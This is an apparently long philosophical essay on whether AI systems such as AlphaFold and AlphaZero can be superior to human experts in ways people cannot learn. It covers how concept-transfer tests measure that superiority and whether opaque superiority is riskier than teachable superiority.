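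The definition is relative to a person and a time, so the same process can be opaque to one person and not to another. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) points out that some algorithms are opaque only to some of their users. A biologist who has never read how AlphaFold works can do so in an afternoon. Nobody knows what most of the network's internal features represent. More research might reveal that, but nobody will ever follow every multiplication behind even one prediction.

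Humphreys thinks science should be judged by what people can do in practice, not in principle. A weather forecast is useless if it takes longer to calculate than the weather takes to arrive. By this standard, AlphaFold's calculations are essentially opaque to people, even if a person with unlimited time and paper could work through them.

People may still be able to learn from essentially opaque models. A model is essentially opaque if people can't know every relevant element of it, so the term also covers a physics-based weather model, even though meteorologists wrote its equations and can explain them. Teaching depends on whether people can grasp the rule a system follows, not on whether they can check each step.

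In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), Eamon Duede draws on the work of fellow philosopher Kathleen Creel to distinguish kinds of transparency. A neural network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, because people can inspect all its weights. But a system is algorithmically transparent only if people can establish which high-level rules turn its input into its output, and structurally transparent only if they can see how its parts carry out those rules. A weather model built from equations is both, but AlphaFold is neither, because it developed its rules during training.

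### The AlphaFold trilemma

Daria Zakharova (2024), a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that AlphaFold forces us to give up one of three plausible claims:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. A prediction that nobody has tested is not scientific knowledge unless it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
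3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way to access it.

Suppose AlphaFold's predictions follow from a folding principle that no human can access. If scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque in this way, that principle is not scientific knowledge. Untested predictions that follow from it are then not scientific knowledge, so AlphaFold does not produce scientific knowledge. Zakharova avoids this conclusion by accepting that scientific knowledge can be strongly opaque.

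Zakharova counts the predictions as knowledge mainly because of how scientists use them. Drug researchers, for example, design molecules to fit a predicted shape and later test the molecules, but not the shape. They would use the shape the same way if it were called "quasi-knowledge". Zakharova also cites Neptune, whose existence astronomers predicted in 1846 from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. But the astronomers used Newton's laws, which they knew, so the example does not show that a prediction can be knowledge when the principle behind it is hidden.

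Those who require a known principle for scientific knowledge argue that a good track record is not enough. We know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because we have a theory of its orbit. We would not call a guru's guess about which discovery will win the next Nobel Prize scientific knowledge, even if the guru had often guessed right before. Zakharova compares trusting AlphaFold's accuracy rate to holding a lottery ticket, since you don't know that your ticket will lose just because only one in a million wins.

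The lottery comparison fits AlphaFold poorly. Every ticket has the same odds whatever its number, whereas AlphaFold's prediction depends on the particular protein's sequence and comes with a confidence score for each residue. The comparison works better where the predictions don't change as they should, which often happened when researchers altered proteins' binding sites.

Zakharova also considers a weaker requirement, under which an untested prediction can be knowledge if it is derived from enough data with suitable methods for filtering out errors. AlphaFold's predictions would then count as knowledge, but not the guru's. Zakharova objects that this only restates that AlphaFold is reliable, and that it is still strange for a known prediction to rest on an unknown principle. That may be strange, but it isn't contradictory, and the weaker requirement seems the better choice because it explains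 why biologists can rely on a predicted shape without anyone having to accept a principle that nobody has seen.

The trilemma also depends on the assumptions that the network contains a general folding principle and that no human could ever access it. Zakharova grants the first for the sake of argument and leaves open whether AlphaFold uses shortcuts instead. Evidence from inside such networks is mixed, with signs of both physics and memorisation. If the network contains no such principle, allowing strongly opaque knowledge doesn't help, because the predictions don't follow from anything suitable. If it contains one that researchers could extract with enough work, that principle is not strongly opaque, and the three claims no longer conflict.

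### Removing the human knower

Zakharova defends strongly opaque knowledge by drawing on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who argues that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social enterprise, not to individual minds. On this view, a result in a library book can be known to science even if nobody is currently thinking about it. As Zakharova presents the account, something counts as scientific knowledge if it states a proposition, science has ways of filtering out errors in it, and it is used in further research or decisions.

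But people can read a library book, and Bird calls accessibility "the principal means" by which knowledge plays its social role. Zakharova goes further, treating human access as an accident of how science has worked so far. Zakharova would count a paper's contents as knowledge if a machine wrote it, another machine reviewed it and further science built on it, even if no human ever read it.

Whether this step succeeds depends on what the knowledge is supposed to be. A predicted shape and the principle behind it do very differently on Bird's conditions:

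| Condition | A predicted protein shape | A folding principle inside AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|
| States a proposition | Yes, as a set of coordinates | Nobody has stated one |
| Science filters out errors | Yes, through contests, experiments and peer review | Only in the predictions |
| Feeds into further work | Yes | Only through the predictions |

The predicted shape meets all three conditions, and any biologist can look it up, so it gives no reason to think scientific knowledge can do without human knowers. Bird's account gives good reason to think that science can know a protein's shape before anyone has opened its database entry.

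Accurate predictions are much weaker evidence for the principle behind them than for the reliability of the predictions themselves, because different principles can produce almost the same predictions. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) argue in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* that AlphaFold 2's success is a reason to think it accurately represents important aspects of the world. They may be right, but success alone doesn't show which aspects. For example, a network can predict a planet's orbit by representing either the force on the planet or the shape of its path.

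Zakharova replies that the hidden mechanism still influences research, since it determines which shapes scientists see. But a sniffer dog's sense of smell influences a police search in the same way, and that doesn't mean scientists know how the dog tells one scent from another.

Humphreys also wants philosophers to stop putting humans at the centre of knowledge, but he is more cautious about removing them altogether. He distinguishes fully automated science from a hybrid in which people work with machines, and says we can completely ignore human abilities only in the automated kind. Structural biology is still a hybrid. Saying that science "knows" AlphaFold's principle would not make any biologist better at predicting a protein's shape without the program.

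### Outside evidence

Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that philosophers worry too much about opacity, because a model can help us understand a phenomenon even if we don't know how the model works, provided enough outside evidence connects the model to the phenomenon. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods shows the difference. Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. After enough moves, the board was segregated. The model shows how mild preferences could produce segregation, whether someone runs it with coins or software, and whether or not they track each coin. It took later studies of real people to provide some evidence that preferences do contribute to segregation.

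Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Its link to the disease is strong, because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer.
- Deep Patient predicts diseases from medical records. It did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests reveals little. The network may therefore have been tracking doctors' decisions as well as disease.
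- The third predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. With five pictures of each man, it scored 91% at telling which of two was gay. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network could have been using grooming and the way people pose for such pictures.

Since the networks are equally opaque but differ in how much they help us understand, Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty is the main obstacle.

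The comparison shows that outside evidence matters, but it doesn't show that opacity is irrelevant. In the skin cancer example, doctors already had most of the understanding before anyone built the network. If the network uses a pattern that doctors have never noticed, someone has to identify the pattern before anyone can test whether it is linked to cancer. Pathologists could learn the sign of dangerous colon cancer only after researchers had found it among the network's highest-risk patches. Sullivan's later paper *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* treats opacity as more important, arguing that scientists need both stronger outside validation and a more transparent model when mistakes would do more harm.

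Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions Sullivan's comparison of neural networks to simple models like Schelling's and treats networks as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without specifying what produces it. This description seems to fit AlphaFold better than Sullivan's comparison does. Schelling proposed a mechanism that others could then look for in real cities, but AlphaFold outputs a protein's shape without any mechanism for a laboratory to look for.

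### Finding an idea and justifying it

Duede argues that a neural network's opacity is a problem when scientists treat its output as the finding, because they then need to evaluate the reasons for it. Opacity does no harm if they use the network to find an idea and then justify the idea by other means.

Duede's example of harmless opacity comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometry was related to an algebraic quantity called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then checked which measurements affected its accuracy most. Three stood out, all components of two complex numbers, *μ* and *λ*. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity,

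*natural slope = Re(λ ÷ μ)*

where *Re* means the real part, and conjectured how it was related to the signature. A conjecture like this needs a proof, and the network's accuracy plays no part in the proof. The mathematicians also ended up with a compact idea that they could explain to others.

Duede gives protein folding as an example of scientists treating a model's output as the finding. Scientists do this when they take a shape from AlphaFold's database and build on it, but they can also use the same prediction as a hypothesis to test. The researchers who used AlphaFold to find the sperm protein Tmem81's partners, for example, justified their claim with evidence from sterile fish and mice.

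Duede also says that a network's past accuracy is usually not enough justification by the standards of most sciences. This judgment seems too strict for AlphaFold. CASP's blind tests are similar to a laboratory's checks of a new instrument on samples whose properties it knows. However, these tests justify trust only for proteins similar to those tested.

### Understanding as an aim of science

The philosopher Henk de Regt argues that scientists should want more than correct answers. According to a summary in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation of it that is consistent, fits the evidence and is based on an intelligible theory. One sign that a theory is intelligible is that scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example,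 someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure.

De Regt's test is close to a concept-transfer test, because both measure what a person can work out about a new case without running the full calculation. AlphaFold does not help a biologist pass such a test. The biologist may know that burying a charged residue inside a protein will probably destabilise the protein, but that idea is older than AlphaFold.

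Intelligibility also depends on scientists' skills, so it can change. In the 1920s the physicist Erwin Schrödinger complained that quantum theory was unintelligible because nobody could visualise it. De Regt argues that visualisation has helped physicists understand some theories but is not always necessary. A folding principle that makes no sense to today's biologists might therefore be intelligible to people with different training.

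For de Regt, a theory doesn't have to be true to provide understanding. He told the podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 225 Henk De Regt*, 2025) that the 18th-century theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to release, gave chemists some understanding even though phlogiston doesn't exist. This is a problem for his view, because if a false theory can provide understanding, so might a neat story about protein folding that predicts much less than AlphaFold. The review raises a similar concern that stories invented to fit the facts could meet de Regt's conditions.

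Empiricists make the more basic objection that explanations are valuable only because they help us account for what we observe. AlphaFold strengthens this objection. When the best predictions came from theories, even someone who cared only about predictions had a reason to want understanding, and AlphaFold removes part of that reason. People may still value understanding for itself, and an explanation can still help with problems the network was not trained on, such as why proteins misfold in disease. *A contextual approach to scientific understanding* (De Regt and Dieks, 2005) calls understanding one of the aims of science, so a system that doesn't provide it could still serve a different aim.

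Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI in physics, takes a stronger position. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), he expects computers to produce solutions in physics, probably soon, that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, because he sees the whole goal of physics as understanding everything from first principles.

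Krenn hopes that new tools, perhaps built with AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. That would work for a long argument made of simple steps, but it would help much less with a prediction that adds up thousands of small effects. Even if the tools succeeded, perhaps nobody would grasp the whole solution. Audiences used to ask de Regt whether a computer-generated explanation would give people understanding. De Regt compares this to asking whether a computer-generated proof helps mathematicians understand why a result is true if none of them can survey the whole proof.

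Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher, helped run the AlphaZero study with grandmasters. Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and a scientist who had only learned to sense the right answer would struggle to explain the idea to colleagues. Physicists who share Krenn's goal would probably want more than a higher score on new cases.

### Knower, instrument or source of evidence

These positions lead to different verdicts on AlphaFold. The rows for Sullivan and de Regt apply their general accounts:

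| Position | What AlphaFold is | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Zakharova | Part of a scientific enterprise that knows | Knowledge of shapes, and of a principle no human can access |
| Instrument view | A reliable device | Readings that people turn into knowledge |
| Duede | An aid to discovery, or an opaque source of findings | Ideas to justify by other means, or claims that are hard to justify |
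| Sullivan | A model with strong evidence for its shapes, but not for any mechanism | Knowledge of shapes, little understanding of folding |
| De Regt | A predictor without an intelligible theory | Predictions, but no new understanding yet |

In Zakharova's version of the first verdict, science has the knowledge, not AlphaFold by itself. The instrument view is older. A review of Humphreys's 2004 book *Extending Ourselves* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes computational devices as the numerical counterparts of laboratory instruments. A biologist can learn from a microscope without knowing any optics, and might learn from AlphaFold in the same way.

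Zakharova objects that designers normally build an instrument on a theory they know, whereas nobody had a general theory of folding to build into AlphaFold. Blind tests can partly make up for the missing theory. A bigger difference is that a microscope or an X-ray detector responds to the sample, while AlphaFold receives only sequences and, in some cases, known structures. An experiment can reveal that a protein takes an unusual shape under particular conditions. AlphaFold has no access to those conditions, so its output is an inference about the protein, not a measurement.

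When nobody has tested a protein shape that AlphaFold predicts, AlphaFold is better described as a "source of evidence" than as an "instrument". Its evidence can be strong enough to act on, and may count as knowledge of the shape where AlphaFold has a good record and its confidence score is high.

Calling AlphaFold a superior scientist would require more than accurate prediction. De Regt's group is developing a test of scientific understanding for people and machines, with questions about what is the case, why it is the case, and what would happen if things were different. De Regt doubts that passing it would amount to real understanding, but AlphaFold wouldn't pass anyway. It can predict a protein's probable shape but can't explain why the protein has that shape. Biologists can use it to answer what-if questions only by running it again on an altered sequence, where its predictions are less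 reliable.

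## Whether the test underestimates the AI's lead

A concept-transfer test gives an AI system credit only for what experts manage to learn from it. A system whose advantage is mostly opaque would therefore do badly on the test, however far ahead it was. As an argument:

1. The test counts only the part of a system's lead that experts learn.
2. Experts cannot learn some of the lead.
3. Therefore the test gives a lower bound on the lead.

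Suppose experts get 50% of new cases right, a model gets 90%, and experts who have studied a concept from the model get 58%. The model's original lead is 40 percentage points, and teaching closes 8 of them, so the transfer share is 8 ÷ 40 = 20%. Treating the 8-point gain as the whole lead would miss the other 32 points and underestimate the lead by a factor of five.

That mistake is easy to avoid, because calculating a transfer share requires measuring the model's lead first. The conclusion also doesn't depend on what experts are able to learn, because if taught experts still score below the model, they have gained less than the whole lead, whatever the reason. The claim that they cannot learn the rest matters only for predicting that some of the lead will stay opaque however good the teaching gets.

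For chess, that claim is safe as far as computing power goes, although Schut and colleagues think the computation may produce ideas people can learn. For AlphaFold, the claim is plausible but largely untested, because few people have tried to extract anything teachable from the system.

The experts' gain from being taught is a lower bound on the model's lead unless the taught experts overtake the model. This can happen because the lead is the number of cases only the model gets right minus the number only the experts get right. Suppose that in 100 cases the experts and the model are both right on 45, the model alone is right on 45, the experts alone are right on 5, and neither is right on the last 5. The model leads by 40 points, but the experts could learn from it on 45 cases. If they learned all of these and forgot nothing, they would gain 45 points and score 95% to the model's 90%, a transfer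 share of 112.5%.

A transfer share can also be misleadingly high if researchers test only the concepts that seem easiest to teach, as the AlphaZero study did with its two filters. If those concepts accounted for a quarter of the AI's lead and experts could learn nothing else, a 20% share on them would be only 5% of the whole lead.

### What a failed test may mean

If experts do no better after a lesson, the system may have nothing to teach them, but there are at least four other explanations.

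| Possible reason for failure | Further test |
|---|---|
| Too few learners | Repeat the trial with several hundred answers per group |
| Poor teaching | Use the same kind of lesson for a concept that people are known to be able to learn |
| Extraction missed the concept | Check whether the method finds a rule that researchers planted in a network |
| The lead comes from computation | Reduce the model's computation and see how much of the lead remains |
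| No teachable concept exists | Search for the most accurate rule short enough to remember |

The number of learners is the easiest to check. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 58%, a trial with a taught and an untaught group needs about

*(2.8 ÷ 0.08)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.58 × 0.42) ≈ 605*

answers per group, if the answers are independent. Thirty experts answering 20 questions each would nearly do. With 52 answers per group, the number of puzzles the four grandmasters tried before their lesson, the chance of detecting the same rise is only about 13%. A study that small would usually miss a real effect of this size.

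Poor teaching is a serious possibility because researchers rarely give people much chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines 74 studies of people working with AI systems. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 gave such feedback in any condition.

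Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI system's advice came with explanations. Without feedback, people who received explanations did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone, by 0.31 on a standardised scale. With feedback, they did better by 0.30, though the interval for that estimate (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. No study varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain this result. The studies also measured how well people did with the AI's help, not what they could do afterwards without it. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to blame the system when a lesson without feedback fails.

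A better check is to teach something people can certainly learn. Researchers could extract a well-known chess idea from AlphaZero, turn it into puzzles in the same way, and give the puzzles to club players who don't know the idea. If the club players learned nothing, the problem would be the format.

Extraction may miss concepts that don't take the form it assumes. Schut and colleagues assumed that concepts are directions in the network's activations, and they looked for a single concept behind each plan, although a plan may combine several. Researchers could find out what such a method misses by planting a known rule in a network. Experts could also study the system's answers without any extraction, as Roycroft did with the table of chess endings. If they improve, there was something to learn that the extraction missed.

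The contribution of computation is easiest to measure in AlphaZero, because researchers can switch off its search and let the network choose moves alone. Any part of its lead that disappears came from searching. AlphaFold has no separate search to switch off, so researchers would have to help the people instead, for example by writing down a candidate rule and giving biologists a program that does the arithmetic. If the biologists then matched AlphaFold, the rule would be a real concept that is too laborious to apply by hand.

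The remaining explanation, that there is nothing to teach, becomes more likely as the others fail.

The score may also understate what the grandmasters learned. Some named AlphaZero's move while working on a puzzle but then chose a different one, which counted as a failure. Schut and colleagues say overthinking may have affected the results. Giving credit for every move a player seriously considered would show whether the lesson had changed how they think.

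### How the test can overstate the lead

The opposite error is also possible, because experts may improve for reasons unrelated to the system's superior knowledge, such as practice. Neither the chess study nor the retina study ruled out practice effects. If practice accounted for 3 of the 8 points in the example, the lesson would explain only 5.

Experts may also pick up the system's habits, such as AlphaZero's tendency to play quiet moves, and the chess study rewarded players for matching them. AlphaZero's move may not be the best one for a person. As Schut and colleagues point out, it trained to play optimally, whereas people can exploit an opponent's tiredness or shortage of time. Researchers could instead have players continue the game from the puzzle position against a strong opponent, and count results rather than matching moves. The retina study avoided this problem because it scored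 answers against the patient's actual sex, not the network's prediction.

Finally, a lesson may only remind experts of something they already know. Schut and colleagues suspect that grandmasters and AlphaZero differ partly in which ideas they treat as relevant to a position. For example, AlphaZero puts less weight on the value of the pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. Grandmasters already know that a sacrifice can be worth making and that play can switch sides. If AlphaZero's puzzles only prompted them to consider these options more often, a human coach could have done the same, and the gain would not be evidence of qualitative superiority. But knowing exactly when a familiar idea works can also be new knowledge. To separate new knowledge from reminders, researchers could give a second group of players a human coach's lesson on the same ideas. Only the gain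 beyond that group's would be evidence that the puzzles taught something people lacked.

These errors inflate the estimate of how much experts learned from the model, but they don't change the 40-point difference in accuracy between the model and untaught experts.

### Whether opaque accuracy counts as superiority

Some would say the uncounted 32 points don't show qualitative superiority. King argues that prediction alone doesn't make a system an autonomous scientist. People define the problem for a predictive model, select its training data and decide what counts as success. The model doesn't necessarily choose which question is worth investigating, propose an explanation or design a decisive experiment. On the instrument view, the model's high score is an achievement of the people who built it.

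Concepts also have advantages that a test on familiar cases will miss. The economics paper *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025) describes an agent who thinks of each situation as a combination of concepts. The agent can use evidence about one situation to draw conclusions about another, and the more concepts it knows, the more informative the samples it can design. The paper also cites a comparison in which explicit models predicted outcomes better than black boxes in settings unlike those they had learned from. A model that leads experts by 40 points on ordinary cases might therefore lead by much less on unusual ones. AlphaFold 3, for instance, often still placed a molecule in its usual position after researchers had altered the binding site so that the molecule should no longer fit.

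The reply is that results determine who is better. A grandmaster who loses to AlphaZero has lost, whether or not anyone can explain its moves. This seems right for qualitative superiority at a single task, which doesn't require a system to explain itself. If experts couldn't catch up even with more time or more colleagues, the AI's lead is qualitative whether or not it can be taught.

King is right about the broader claim, since predicting protein shapes better does not make a system better at science. The reply also depends on who chooses the cases. King observes that nature does not try to deceive scientists, so a model's record on natural proteins is a fair guide to how it will do on similar ones. But a human opponent can look for the unusual cases where a model fails, so a lead measured on ordinary cases may overstate how often the model would win.

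### Whether better teaching would shrink the opaque part

What counts as opaque depends partly on how well people can teach, and researchers have proposed several ways to do it better.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for concepts that machines have and people lack. Chess players can say "fork" or "pin" instead of describing the pattern each time, and combine such words to discuss a plan. To create a new word, the researchers add an entry to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it.

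In one experiment, researchers had Gemma, a Google language model, rate its own answers, and trained a word to stand for what it rated as good. Gemma's average rating was 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for extremely "good" answers and 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. Gemma refused a request for a recipe that was extremely *not* "good". This helps a person see what the word means, because Gemma often gave refusals its lowest ratings. But the experiment did not test whether anyone learned the concept. The researchers expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as AI systems surpass people at more tasks, so better teaching might only keep the part people don't understand from growing.

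In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma to explain its new words in English. They then replaced each word with its explanation to see whether the effect was the same. Across seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers, the words produced an average of 92% of the intended change in Gemma's answers, and the explanations produced 83%.

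Some of the explanations worked only on AI models. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant "in a single sentence". Asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median response of Gemini, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. A person would be unlikely to guess that "lack" meant "short", so an explanation that works on a second AI system may still teach people nothing. This is a problem for any study that uses a network as a stand-in for a human pupil.

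Conversation could help a teacher notice such misunderstandings. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want language models to track what a learner knows and adapt their explanations to it. Their example is a hypothetical chess tutor based on AlphaZero. If a player understood sacrifices but struggled with slower manoeuvring, the tutor would choose puzzles just beyond what the player could do alone, and answer questions. Such a tutor would be hard to evaluate, because every conversation would be different and the learner's replies would shape the lesson.

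There is evidence that this style of teaching works for ordinary school topics. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial of LearnLM, Google's conversational tutor, in UK classrooms. Among pupils who needed help, those who got it from LearnLM were 10.1 percentage points more likely (interval 4.6 to 15.4) to succeed on the next topic than those who got fixed hints. If better teaching gave the experts in the example another 10 points, they would score 68% and the transfer share would rise from 20% to 45%. But people already know how to teach school topics, so the benefit might be much smaller for a concept that no person has ever understood.

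Language models can also explain what skilled people do but can't explain themselves. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave 320 mathematics tutoring conversations to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each conversation ended with a pupil's mistake and came with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's. GPT-4o wrote down the steps the experts seemed to follow. People who had never tutored mathematics then studied one of several sets of guidance and replied to new mistakes. GPT-4o rated how useful and how caring their replies were, each on a scale from 0 to 10.

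| Guidance for novices | Experts' lead over novices, in points | Share of the original gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | – |
| Steps that experts described in interviews | 0.43 | 49% |
| Steps that GPT-4o inferred from the conversations | −0.09 | 110% |

GPT-4o's account of the experts' skill was a better lesson than the experts' own. Its advantage was mainly that novices wrote more caring replies, with no clear difference in usefulness. GPT-4o instructed novices to acknowledge the pupil's effort and end with encouragement, whereas the experts listed encouragement as one option among many. Since GPT-4o also scored the replies, some of the improvement may reflect a bias in its scoring. This is a concern because language models in an earlier trial favored lessons that turned out not to help people.

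A biologist could try the same method on AlphaFold by giving a language model thousands of sequences with their predicted shapes and asking for the rules that connect them. Success with tutors is only limited evidence that this would work. Humans can learn what expert tutors know, because the tutors learned it themselves, but AlphaFold's predictions may depend on patterns that no human can learn.

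Better teaching would therefore probably shrink the opaque part of many leads, but nobody can say by how much. It would help most where people could apply the idea once they understood it, and least where the system's advantage comes from calculation or from thousands of small effects.

### Measures that need no teaching

The simplest alternative is to measure the accuracy gap itself. It includes the opaque part of the lead and doesn't depend on the quality of a lesson. Chess ratings do this for playing strength. On the Elo scale, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score, on average,

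*1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))*

of the available points, so a lead of 382 points corresponds to 90%. Schut and colleagues note that the scale applies to both people and machines. But an accuracy gap depends on which cases are in the test, and it doesn't reveal whether the lead is one of speed or of quality.

Researchers could measure how much time or how many colleagues experts need to match the model. They would give some experts an hour, others a week, and others a month in teams of increasing size. If the experts eventually matched the model's accuracy, its lead would be one of speed or numbers, but any gap that remained after their accuracy levelled off would be one of quality. The researchers would have to specify which tools the experts may use, such as a laboratory or their own prediction software. Such a trial would be expensive, and the studies of grandmasters, pathologists and eye doctors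 did not include one.

Combining it with a concept-transfer test would separate the parts of a lead. Here is the earlier example with made-up results for a team with plenty of time, assuming that more time or more people wouldn't help it further. The model scores 90% throughout.

| | One expert, one hour | Twenty experts, one month |
|---|---|---|
| Untaught | 50% | 70% |
| Taught | 58% | 75% |

Giving the expert more time and colleagues closes 20 points of the AI's 40-point lead. The other 20 points are qualitative superiority. Teaching closes 5 of those, and the remaining 15 stay opaque. The lesson raises the score of a single expert short on time by 8 points but the team's by only 5, because the team would have worked out some of it unaided.

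With these numbers, the standard test underestimates qualitative superiority, since it measures a gain of 8 points when the true figure is 20. But if the untaught team had reached 86%, only 4 points of the lead would have been qualitative, and the same 8-point gain would have been double the true figure.

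## Whether opaque superiority is more dangerous than teachable superiority

To compare the dangers fairly, we need two systems that outperform experts by the same margin, one whose advantage experts can mostly learn and one whose advantage they can't learn at all. Both give the same correct answers on ordinary cases. The difference matters when something goes wrong, when someone wants to use the ability for harm, or when people want to do without the system.

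### Accidents

Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but nobody could explain how it works until 1995. In *Intellectual Debt*, a chapter that grew out of a 2019 essay, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain says a society takes on intellectual debt when it relies on an answer before anyone knows why it is right. Such debt can be worth having, and Zittrain thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism is unknown. But machine learning extends this practice from drug discovery to many other fields, so the debt is growing quickly.

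One risk of an opaque system is that nobody can tell how it will handle an unusual case. Students at MIT changed the pixels of a cat photograph so slightly that people saw no difference, yet Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. They also made a plastic turtle that the classifier labelled a rifle from every angle. Programs that predict protein structures failed in a similar way when they still placed ATP in binding pockets that could no longer hold it.

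Researchers caught the ATP mistake because they already knew how charge and size affect binding. When a system's superiority is opaque, experts lack that kind of check and have good reason to stop trusting their own doubts about its predictions. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the model alone is right on 45 and the experts alone on 5, so when exactly one side is right, it is the model nine times out of ten. Experts who notice this will sensibly defer to the model, and they will probably still defer when it fails on an unusual case.

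Experts who have learned the idea behind a prediction can often tell when that prediction is likely to fail. For example, a biologist who knows that opposite charges help hold two strands together will expect the strands to bind less tightly if a mutation removes one of the charges. Zittrain argues more generally that people who understand a theory get advance warning when it begins to fail.

Teachable ideas can cause accidents too. In the Island Game, people who read a seven-clause rule played worse than people who had taught themselves, and a doctor who has half learned a new diagnostic sign might harm patients. But people tend to misapply an idea in different ways, whereas a widely used model makes the same mistake everywhere.

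*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) compares relying on the same AI tools to planting a single crop, which is efficient until a pest arrives. If most laboratories use the same predictor, their agreement is a weak check on its predictions, as it was for the two teams that found the sperm protein Tmem81.

Messeri and Crockett also argue that scientists may not notice how little they understand. Scientists may treat an accurate model as a description of a phenomenon's causes, which would have been a mistake with the network that predicted orbits. They may also believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those AI tools can test.

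The experiments behind this argument mostly involved non-scientists. Online volunteers felt they understood a phenomenon better after learning that scientists understood it, and students who answered test questions with AI assistance overestimated their own knowledge. Specialists in protein folding don't seem to have this illusion of understanding, since they still describe the physics as unsolved. The risk is probably greater for scientists who use a model from outside their field, because they are less likely to recognise an implausibly good result.

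Opacity also makes accidents harder to diagnose. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that two Amazon sellers were asking $1.7 million and $2.1 million for an ordinary used book about flies. One seller's program set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other's set its price at 127.059% of the first. Each day the prices therefore grew by a factor of

*0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268*

At that rate, a $100 book costs more than $1.7 million after 41 days. This accident came from the interaction between the programs, since neither rule was opaque. The rules were simple enough that Eisen could work them out from a few days of prices. If two neural networks had set the prices, the same spiral could have happened and would have been much harder to explain. Messeri and Crockett expect this problem in science as researchers combine many predictive models, and think it may become hard even to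 notice an error.

### Misuse

The debate about AI models that design biological molecules shows why a teachable lead can be more dangerous. An ability that helps a chemist design a medicine might help someone else design something harmful. Many proposals for preventing this depend on controlling access to the model. A developer can keep the model on its own servers, check who its users are, refuse some requests and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Developers can also leave sensitive data out of training.

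No one can take a concept back from people who have learned it, the way a company can close a user's account on a model. They can teach it to others and apply it to purposes its discoverers never considered. The discovery that males need Tmem81 to be fertile, for example, could help doctors diagnose infertility or help a company develop a contraceptive, and neither would need AlphaFold. People could spread and apply a harmful concept just as freely.

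But a developer can restrict access to a model only while controlling every copy. A neural network's weights are a file, and once someone has published or stolen that file, nobody can retrieve every copy. Each copy has the system's full ability, including the part no person could learn.

A hostile user may also need less training to use a model than to apply a new concept, since applying a concept usually requires understanding it, while almost anyone can ask a model for an answer. In biology, either approach would still require materials and laboratory skills. A beginner therefore probably gains more from access to a model, while an expert may gain more from a concept, because it can be adapted in private without leaving a record on a developer's server.

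Ideas also spread to defenders. Chemists who know which part of a molecule kills resistant bacteria can all work on better antibiotics without permission to use the model that found it. Teachable superiority seems to carry a greater risk of misuse than opaque superiority when developers guard their models well and the idea is more useful for attack than for defence. If the weights are public, teachable superiority has little or no disadvantage.

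### Concentration of power

Companies often own the data that produce the best predictions, and they may be satisfied with answers that nobody can explain. Zittrain therefore worries that intellectual debt will build up inside private firms, out of reach of the academics who would most like to find the missing theory. Just as lenders have some control over borrowers, a model's owner has some control over the people who depend on its answers, because the owner can raise the price or withdraw the service. If customers could learn the idea behind the answers, they could stop using the service.

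Opacity also keeps competitors from catching up by studying the method, but they can still build their own system. Other groups did this from AlphaFold 2's published design, without first learning a new principle of folding. Their success suggests that secrecy, data and computing power protect a lead more than opacity does. Opacity matters most when a competitor lacks the data and computing power to build a system and could have caught up only by understanding the idea.

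A company can also try to keep a concept secret, but this is harder than keeping a model secret, because employees who know the concept take it with them when they leave. An employee who has only used an opaque model takes much less.

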